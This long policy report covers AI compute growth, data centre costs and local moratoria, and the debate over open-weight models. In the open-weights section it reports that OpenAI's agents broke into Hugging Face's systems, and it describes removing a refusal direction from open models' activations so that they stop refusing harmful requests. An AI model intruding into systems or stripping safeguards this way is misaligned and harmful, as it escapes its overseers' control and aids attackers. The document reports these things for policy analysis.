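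Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers find many improvements by training models, and some of these work only at large scale. If efficiency only doubled each year, the overhang would be 4 × 4 = 16 times. Companies would also have rented the new chips to users, who would still want them on the day the pause ended.

The jump also depends on how governments end the pause. They could raise the limit in steps, for instance by letting effective training compute grow twelvefold in each of the first two years. Laboratories would then have to train the intermediate models.

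The land speed record offers examples both for and against the claim that an overhang leads to a sudden jump. In 1939 John Cobb set the record at nearly 370 miles an hour, before the war stopped further attempts. Aircraft engines improved greatly during the war, but when Cobb returned in 1947 he drove the same car, with its old engines, and raised the record by only about 7%. In the 1960s drivers put jet engines into cars, after aircraft makers had spent two decades improving them, and the record went from about 400 to 600 miles an hour in roughly two years. The better engines produced a jump only once somebody had built a car that could use them. AI laboratories could probably take advantage of an overhang faster than racing drivers did, since they would have spent the pause planning their next models.

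Even if a compute overhang is a real danger, it is a poor reason to build more compute, because more chips make the overhang larger. Altman argued in 2023 that developing AI early, while chips were relatively scarce, would leave less of an overhang. That argument supports training models sooner, and every new data centre weakens it. Somebody who wants a pause and fears a jump in capabilities when it ends should want to slow construction as well.

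### Can a company promise to use compute for people?

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" rather than to a race for recursive self-improvement. He added that Meta had made this commitment and other laboratories could do the same. His argument addresses the worry that more compute will make the frontier advance faster and become riskier.

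He has a point, because a chip answering a user's question can't also run an experiment on the next model. But giving users a majority share does not limit the amount left for self-improvement. Suppose Meta has 100 units of compute and gives 80 to users and 20 to self-improvement. If its stock triples every year, as the world's did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, it will have 900 units after two years. The same split will then leave 180 units for self-improvement, nine times as much as before. A cap on the amount would be a stronger promise, though better algorithms would gradually weaken that too.

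It is also hard to say what counts as serving people. When a Meta engineer asks an agent to improve the company's training code, Meta could put the work in either category.

Outsiders have no good way to check how Meta divides its compute between the two uses. Zuckerberg gave no percentage, and a company can switch many of its chips from one use to the other within hours. Goodman objects that technology companies would decide the split for themselves, so Zuckerberg's assurance amounts to "trust us". An auditor with access to logs of each chip's activity could measure the split, and a government could set a binding figure in a permit or contract. The White House accord, which Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg's post, provides for outside auditors of safety controls. But companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot.

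For now, Meta can probably keep its promise without giving up much. Muse takes a lot of compute to run and needs paying users to be profitable, so Meta has good commercial reasons to use most of its chips to serve them. If a rival pulled ahead through self-improvement, Meta would have a strong reason to break the promise and would risk only its reputation by doing so.

### Is the buildout a bubble?

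Some investors think companies are building far more than their customers will ever pay for. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In late October, shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in their worst trading day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were worried about both its AI spending and slow growth in its search business.

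CoreWeave and similar firms, which rent out AI chips, are more exposed because they have borrowed tens of billions of dollars in the expectation that demand will keep growing very fast. Blodget (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic's revenue barely grew from July to September. The quarterly total still rose by almost half, which can happen if most of the growth came before the quarter began. 母 reports that the investor Michael Burry suspects AI executives talk about slowing down partly to give an acceptable reason for a slowdown in growth that they can't prevent.

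The companies reply that customers are already waiting for the computing power they are building. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% in a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. This growth is good evidence that the chips already running have users, but much weaker evidence that demand will justify contracts that run to 2045, particularly since some of the biggest customers are AI laboratories that themselves depend on investors.

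If there is a crash, part of what the companies have built will keep its value. After the telecoms crash of 2001, the fibre-optic cable already laid stayed useful for decades. Chips age faster than cable. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

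A crash would hurt shareholders and lenders, and perhaps the wider economy, but the compute would still exist. Bankrupt owners would sell it cheaply to hospitals and start-ups, and also to anyone who wanted to train a frontier model. The risk of a bubble is a strong reason for governments not to guarantee the industry's loans, but a weaker reason to stop companies from building with their own money.

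## What do data centres cost the places that host them, and does blocking them slow AI?

Shareholders and lenders will lose most if companies have built too much, but people who live near data centres live with the downsides either way. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Opponents most often mentioned water and energy use, followed by quality of life, higher bills and pollution, particularly noise.

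### How a data centre changes other people's bills

In much of the United States, a grid operator buys power from the cheapest plants first and pays all of them the price of the last plant it needs. Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts and can get them for $40 per megawatt-hour. A data centre adds 300 megawatts of demand, so the operator also needs an older plant that costs $50. Everyone now pays $50, so households pay a quarter more for energy even though the data centre pays in full for its own.

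Some operators also hold capacity auctions, in which they pay power plant owners to promise to be available when demand peaks. New plants take years to build, so extra demand can raise the auction price steeply. At PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, the price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to about $270 for 2025/26. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) attributes part of the increase to growing demand, mostly from data centres.

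A data centre may need new power lines and substations. Utilities usually recover the cost of these from all their customers over several decades, so households can help pay for equipment that only the data centre needed. If the data centre closes before the equipment is paid off, households may have to cover its share as well.

But data centres can lower prices, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for it. A data centre then buys another 250 million. If serving it adds $10 million to the network's costs, the charge falls to 8.8 cents for everyone, but if it adds $40 million, the charge rises to 11.2 cents. The effect on bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for any that must be added.

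### What has happened to prices?

Until recently, power tended to get cheaper where demand grew. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that real retail prices fell by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour over five years in the states where demand grew fastest. Utilities were spending mostly on maintenance, and higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. E3 notes that PJM was an exception.

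This pattern doesn't prove that data centres lowered prices, because companies like to build where power is already cheap. Watten and colleagues at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund, tried to separate the two explanations in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). They compared the location of data centres with the 1947 plan for America's interstate highways, presumably because planners drew those routes long before current electricity prices could have influenced them. They concluded that data centres had lowered household prices.

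Two university working papers found small increases in power prices instead. Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026) covers one, by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) covers the other. Zhou, Xia and colleagues' *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres they have announced in Texas.

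| Study | Data centres covered | Effect on household prices | Yearly cost for a home using 10,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | Added from 2019 to 2024 | Down roughly 6% | About $110 less |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, in Nordqvist | Added from 2020 to 2025, at selected utilities | Up 0.17 cents per kWh | $17 more |
| MIT, in EconoTimes | United States | Up 2.1% | About $40 more |
| Zhou and colleagues | 38.9 gigawatts planned in Texas by 2030 | Up 1.64 cents per kWh | $164 more |

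(The dollar figures for EPRI and MIT assume a price of about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.)

Household electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, according to Utility Dive (2026). Even by the MIT estimate, data centres caused only a small part of that rise, so voters probably blame them for increases that mostly had other causes. After adjusting for inflation, average retail prices in 2025 were 3% above their 2019 level and 6% below their 2010 level, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*.

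Some local effects are large, though, even where national averages are not. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four major grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas, according to Bot Mutiny's *Data Centers Paid 38% of the Grid Costs Tied to Their Growth* (2026). Data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in grid infrastructure costs linked to their growth that year. The remaining $5.13 billion, most of which fell on residents, would be about $40 for every household in the country, and more for those on the four grids. Lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share, CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest* (2026) reports.

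Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that 2025 may have been a turning point, when data centres began to outgrow some regional grids. That would reconcile most of the studies, because new customers help pay for a grid with spare capacity but make power more expensive once that capacity runs out. It would also explain how Energy Secretary Chris Wright could call data centres a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity" while many campaign advertisements claimed the opposite. McDonald (2026) examines this dispute in *Data Centers and Electricity Prices*. Wright's claim fits much of the country up to 2024 but not Dallas in 2025.

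### Water, jobs and taxes

Evidence about water is patchy. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) found no national or state-wide registry of data centres' water use. Developers often treat the figures as trade secrets and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Residents of Botetourt County, Virginia, learned after a legal fight that a proposed Google data centre might use 2 to 8 million gallons a day. That is as much as 7,000 to 27,000 homes use, at about 300 gallons per household a day.

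That project uses an unusually large amount of water. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Water use depends largely on the cooling system. Evaporating water cools chips cheaply, while a closed loop reuses the same water but usually takes more electricity, so a rule that saves water can increase demand on the grid.

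The Virginian auditors also found that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people full-time, though its construction may employ 1,500 at its peak. This is very few permanent jobs for such a large investment. Campaigners such as Local Progress, a network of local officials, argue in *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026) that the promised benefits rarely arrive.

Tax revenue is a better reason to host a data centre. In five Virginia localities where the industry is established, data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. But the state gave up $928 million in sales tax in the 2023 financial year through its exemption for the industry. A county with many data centres can gain substantial revenue while taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia help to pay for it, and a neighbouring county on the same grid may get higher bills and no revenue. Bridges reports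 that Virginia's legislators have been debating whether to end the exemption.

### Moratoria and ballots

Many local governments have responded with a moratorium. According to Hunter, the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab at the University of Virginia had found more than 300 in force in 45 states by early November 2026. Local governments passed 73 of the moratoria on its list in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The most common length is a year, and officials have extended at least 25 of the moratoria. Some places, such as Oshkosh in Wisconsin, passed one before any developer had proposed a data centre.

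Other counts differ widely. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes outright bans. S&P Global reported that the Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 local moratoria in July, but that count is almost certainly incomplete because the DIGS lab lists more than 54 for June alone.

States have been more cautious. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped issuing certain environmental permits for new or expanded data centres for one year. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of about 1,800 projects that want to connect to the state's grid, according to Cardinal News. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support.

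On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results limited development. A yes vote would have restricted data centres in 28 of the measures and allowed or supported them in the other 13 (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Hunter cites a later count of 47 measures, with 46 results against data centres. Measures in favour of data centres won an average of 20% of the vote.

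The results are lopsided, even for places where residents were angry enough to force a vote. Of the 38 measures counted in September, 31 reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country. Some of the votes were only advisory, and others set conditions instead of banning anything. Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires financial guarantees from developers that want tax incentives.

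Two weeks later, on 17 November, a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for a national moratorium on data centre construction. They want Congress to pass a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt it until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, had backed a national moratorium in June. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, so it has little chance before 2029.

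### What Congress has done instead

Congress has focused on who pays the costs of data centres. In 2026 the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to absorb the cost of their electricity, though regulators could still reject the idea (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, mostly speeds up federal permits for power plants, transmission lines and pipelines. It also narrows environmental reviews and makes it harder for a president to revoke permits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to new AI sites. Most environmental groups opposed it, but renewable energy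 companies supported it because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines.

The Act also makes data centres pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them. Before a utility builds anything for a data centre, it must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the operator. The operator may still owe money if it leaves early. Utilities can't charge other customers extra retail costs tied to the data centre, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has until early March 2027 to propose detailed rules.

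These clauses may do less for households than their supporters expect. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, transmission charges caused only 32% of the increase in household costs. The other 68% came through wholesale prices, which rise for everybody when demand grows, without any regulator assigning the cost. Even if the law removed the transmission part entirely, households would still pay about 1.1 cents more per kilowatt-hour. More power plants would help with the rest. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cut the total increase in the model from 1.64 to 0.92 cents.

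In ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), Wright says that developers will now have to supply power for their sites and make sure that prices in the surrounding community don't rise. Whether they do will depend on the commission's rules and on how fast anyone can build the power plants.

The Act leaves local moratoria largely alone. Data centres rarely need federal permits, so states and local governments still decide whether most of them go ahead.

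### Do bans restrain frontier AI?

Local bans probably have little effect on frontier AI, because developers can build elsewhere. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and even 500 bans would cover little more than 1% of them. Far fewer places are suitable, since a large data centre needs land, fibre-optic cable and a great deal of power, so a ban in one of them could delay a developer by a year or two. But companies still seem able to find very large sites. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reported New York's moratorium alongside a $50 billion investment by Meta in Louisiana and a $19 billion lease by Anthropic in Kentucky, although the moratorium did not necessarily drive either project out of New York.

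A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, because companies would have to build abroad. Training would move more easily than inference. A laboratory can train a model anywhere with enough power and chips, whereas some services need to be near their users to respond quickly, and some customers can't send their data overseas. A moratorium could therefore drive frontier training to countries where American regulators have less control over it and the weights may be easier for foreign spies to steal. The US government could prevent some of this if it were willing to refuse export licences for the chips.

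Companies that stayed would have to choose what to cut. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, expects 200 next year, and plans to use 60 of them for training and research and 140 to serve users. A moratorium would leave it with 100. If it thinks it is in a race, it may still use 60 for training and research, leaving 40 for users. The moratorium would then cut the compute planned for users by more than two-thirds without slowing frontier development.

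A ban that lasted several years would probably slow training as well. Laboratories pay for new models with money from customers and investors, and they would get less from both if they could not expand. Researchers also need more and more compute for experiments.

Even so, AI would keep improving. If a moratorium froze the world's stock of chips, better algorithms alone would raise effective compute about sixfold a year, compared with about 20-fold at recent rates of chip growth. In practice the stock would keep growing, because companies would finish the sites already under construction and put newer, more efficient chips into old buildings.

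A shortage of data centres would also change who gets to use AI. With fewer places to install chips, demand for new ones might fall, but renting a chip that is already running would cost more. Universities, start-ups and most safety researchers would lose access before frontier laboratories did. The companies that already own most of the world's AI data centres could charge higher rents, which is a concern for opponents who dislike the power of large technology companies.

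A moratorium can still be useful if it gives residents and officials time to decide democratically. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes local pauses as a chance for them to put stronger protections in place. This argument is convincing for a county that has just discovered a secret deal with a developer, because a year is long enough to hold hearings and write rules on noise, water and financial guarantees.

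The case for blocking data centres is less convincing for AI safety, because a county council has no authority over how a laboratory trains its models. Congress does, and the Sanders bill would give the industry a strong reason to accept regulation, since nobody could build until a law passed. But the bill's condition is vague. Congress could meet it with a weak law, or fail to agree and leave the ban in place for years, which would also delay hospitals' access to existing models. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* warns that broad bans could damage the digital economy. Restricting the training of frontier models directly would be a better way to slow frontier development, if governments can enforce it.

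### Local costs or AI itself?

Most opposition to data centres seems to come from concerns about local costs and water. The DIGS lab examined moratoria prompted by community concerns and found that most of the reasons involved utility rates, water or higher costs. Brookings observes that distrust of AI and large technology companies adds to the opposition, because data centres are the part of the industry that people can see. Both motives were present at the Democrats' event on 17 November. The bill refers to the dangers of AI, while Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, air and water.

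People with these two motives want different things. Suppose a company offers to build its own power plant, reuse its cooling water and pay for a new school. Many local opponents would accept, but someone who fears superintelligence would object as much as before. Moving the project to the next state would satisfy the local opponents but do nothing to address the fear of superintelligence.

The November votes are therefore good evidence that Americans don't want to pay for data centres, and much weaker evidence that they want AI to slow down. Advocates of restraint who rely on local anger could lose many allies if the new federal law keeps bills down. Many of the moratoria expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when local officials will have to decide whether better terms are enough.

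## What is the case for open weights?

More data centres would make AI cheaper to run, but customers of closed models would still depend on a few vendors. Advocates of open weights want people to have their own copies of the models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published the best-known statement of this case in their open-weights letter of July 2026. They argue that open weights cut costs, increase competition and give customers control over their own data and models. They also argue that outsiders can inspect open models, and that defenders need these models to counter attackers who use AI.

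### Why the letter appeared in July

On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them at the end of the month. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

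Since 2025, officials had been looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host. The Next Web reported that nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House on 23 July not to crack down. The letter came out the next day.

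The signatories defend open weights in general and do not mention China or Moonshot. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that nobody in Washington was then trying to ban open weights in general. Officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. But the distinction matters little to a company that wants the best open model, because that model is Chinese.

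After the protests, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. By November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports. Beijing could also cut off the supply, and in July it was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

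### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

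By this measure, open models have not been steadily catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

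Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result by different methods. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

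Public test scores may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* uses results from 17 benchmarks to estimate that they trail closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models for tests they have seen. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open models struggled even with those.

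### Are open models cheaper?

The signatories say that open weights let a company use cheap, specialised models for most jobs and expensive frontier models only for the hardest ones, which can save a lot of money.

| Closed model | Open model | Work compared | Closed, per task | Open, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity tasks that both always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 |
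| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity tasks that both always solved | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | A general index of ability | About $5.90 | $2.11 |

AISI's cybersecurity comparisons cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they leave out the work for which a customer might need the more expensive model. The last row comes from *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026), which adds that K3.1 Pro is slower and gives longer answers. K3.1 Pro also scored slightly lower on the index, with 55 points to Opus 5.5's 58.

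Openness explains only part of the difference in price. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, before it had published the weights. It charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model.

Publishing the weights can push prices down further, because other companies can then host the model. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens that cost $4 in compute. Customers must pay $10 or use something else if the model is closed, but if it is open, another company can offer the same model for $6 and a third for $5.

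The customers gain, but the developer earns less money to train its next model. The signatories don't explain who will pay for that training instead. Nvidia can afford to give models away because the people who use them need chips, and Amazon can because those people rent its servers. A company that makes its money by selling access to its models has much less reason to publish them. Even Meta, which earns its money from advertising, kept the stronger of its two August models closed.

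### Who uses them, and do they increase competition?

American companies increasingly use Chinese open models because they cost less and are nearly as good as domestic ones, according to Axios. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive work such as back-office automation. According to the newsletter, though, many people still pay for the best closed model for the most valuable tasks.

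The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, counted downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By August 2025 the leading American models and the leading Chinese models had each been downloaded about 300 million times in total, and the Chinese total was growing faster. Developers also adapt open models by training them further. By then, more than 40% of the new adapted language models on the site were based on Qwen, while the share based on Meta's Llama had fallen to 15% from almost 50% a year earlier. These counts are old and measure use only roughly, since a model downloaded once can serve many customers or none.

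Open weights create rivals for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the strongest ones are Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would hurt competition more than it may sound. By Raschka's measure, a ban in December would have forced American users of open models to fall back on Ergo and lose about three months of progress. In July they would have had to use something weaker, because Ergo's weights came out only on 1 December.

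Competition from open models has not yet displaced the leaders. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Open models may still limit what the leaders can charge. The identical prices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with that, though competition from closed rivals could also explain OpenAI's pricing.

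### Control over data and models

A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on the vendor, who can change the model, raise its price or retire it. The company also depends on the vendor's government. In June 2026, after reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards on hacking, officials invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone who had already downloaded an open model could have kept using it through such a dispute.

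An open model also lets a hospital or bank process confidential records without sending them to an AI vendor. This is probably the best commercial argument for open weights, because a closed vendor can promise to protect the records but can't offer the same assurance that they never leave the building.

But few organisations can run the largest models themselves. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Most companies that use K3 will therefore rent it from a cloud provider, which receives their data much as a closed vendor would. They can still switch providers and keep the same model. Smaller open models are easier to run in-house. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

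Running a model in-house also doesn't make its output trustworthy. The ATOM Project reports that some American organisations have been slow to adopt Chinese models because they worry about hidden backdoors and insecure code. Some licences also limit what users may do. Liquid AI, an American developer, restricts how companies that make $10 million or more a year can use its models.

### Can outsiders make open models safer?

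The signatories argue that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, many researchers can look for problems and develop safeguards.

Some safety research needs the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. A researcher who uses a closed model over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs. With the weights, she can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models and found that a single pattern in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused harmful requests. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing these requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too.

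That discovery helps developers understand how fragile their safeguards are. It also gives anyone who holds the weights a cheap way to remove them.

Much other testing works without open weights. AISI, for example, used the same tasks to measure the hacking skills of open and closed models. Developers of closed models could also give selected researchers supervised access to the weights, which would allow most of the same experiments. But the developers would choose the researchers and might avoid their critics. Open weights let a doctoral student in any country do the work without asking a developer for permission, though the model she studies is several months behind the frontier and may lack the abilities that most need studying.

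### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face provides the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's monitoring caught them, and its staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack log with closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The vendor's safeguards blocked the requests because the attack commands in the log made them resemble an attack. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had released in June, on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the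 analysis took hours instead of days and sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Sacks thought the episode showed that American safeguards were weakening defenders. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure. It said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Zuckerberg's claim that Hugging Face used open models to patch its systems goes a little further than the disclosure, which credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis.

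AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, yet it was good enough to make sense of an attack by some of OpenAI's most advanced agents. Reading the log of an attack seems to be easier than carrying one out. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders need a capable open model, but not that they need one at the frontier.

Closed laboratories can also help defenders by lifting restrictions for people they trust. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They would not have had this head start if Anthropic had published the weights. A similar scheme might have let Hugging Face use Claude in July. But a small company under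 attack at the weekend can't wait for approval, and many small companies would never think to apply beforehand.

The lack of refusals that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also makes it useful to criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Equal access does not help attackers and defenders equally, because a defender who finds a flaw still has to write a fix and get everyone to install it. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, even Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, published an essay titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

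### Are open weights like open-source software?

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software. Programmers began sharing such software in the 1980s, when many companies thought progress required tight control of code, and most of the internet now depends on it.

The comparison with open-source software works well for the economic arguments. Both software and weights cost almost nothing to copy, so thousands of companies can build on one developer's work without paying to repeat it. Users of either can adapt it to their needs and change suppliers. A start-up that trains Qwen further on its own customer records is doing much what earlier start-ups did with Linux.

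The comparison with open-source software works less well for security, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. A programmer can open the source code of a login system and find a mistake in the lines that check the password, which is why advocates of open source say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". But no particular line among Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers determines when it refuses a request, and a backdoor would look like any other set of numbers, so even a thousand people reading the file would learn almost nothing. Researchers can test the model's behaviour and, with experiments like Arditi's, learn a little about how it works inside.

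In this respect weights are more like a finished program than its source code, which corresponds more closely to the training code and data. A few developers, such as the American institute Ai2 with its Olmo models, also publish these. Outsiders can then check what went into the model and could in principle retrain it, though the ATOM Project estimates that leading in open models takes several clusters of at least 10,000 advanced chips.

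This also affects who makes the improvements. Volunteers can each fix a small part of Linux, and its maintainers combine the fixes into the next version. Users of Kimi K3 can adapt their own copies, but they have no similar way to combine thousands of adaptations into K4, so Moonshot has to train it. If Moonshot closed its next model, or if Beijing forbade the export, users would keep K3 but have no right to its successor, and they would slowly fall behind.

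Fixes are also less likely to reach the users who matter when the flaw is in an open-weight model. When programmers find a flaw in open-source software, they publish a corrected version, and most users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. A flaw in a model's safeguards mainly endangers other people, so somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old version, and the developer can't force an update.

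### Weights that nobody can recall

The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that closed models carry risks too, and that governments should avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

That rule works for a closed model, which its vendor can withdraw after the first serious harm, and for an open model whose abilities are already widely available. It works poorly for the first open model that can do something new and dangerous, because thousands of people may have copies by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

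Governments could instead require tests before release. Just Security's article proposes this for all models, open and closed, American and Chinese, with access to the American market depending on the results. Such tests would delay users' access to open weights but preserve most of the benefits that the signatories describe. Moonshot waited 12 days between launching Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. Another month of testing would have raised the model's lag at release from 64 days to about 94, and users could still have adapted it and run it cheaply and privately.

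## What dangers do open weights add, and what reduces them?

A month of testing before release is worth the delay only if the published model would let people do harm they couldn't already do. Researchers call this extra harm the marginal risk of a release. It depends on what attackers can do without the model and how quickly defenders can respond, and both differ greatly between hacking and biology.

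### What a developer gives up

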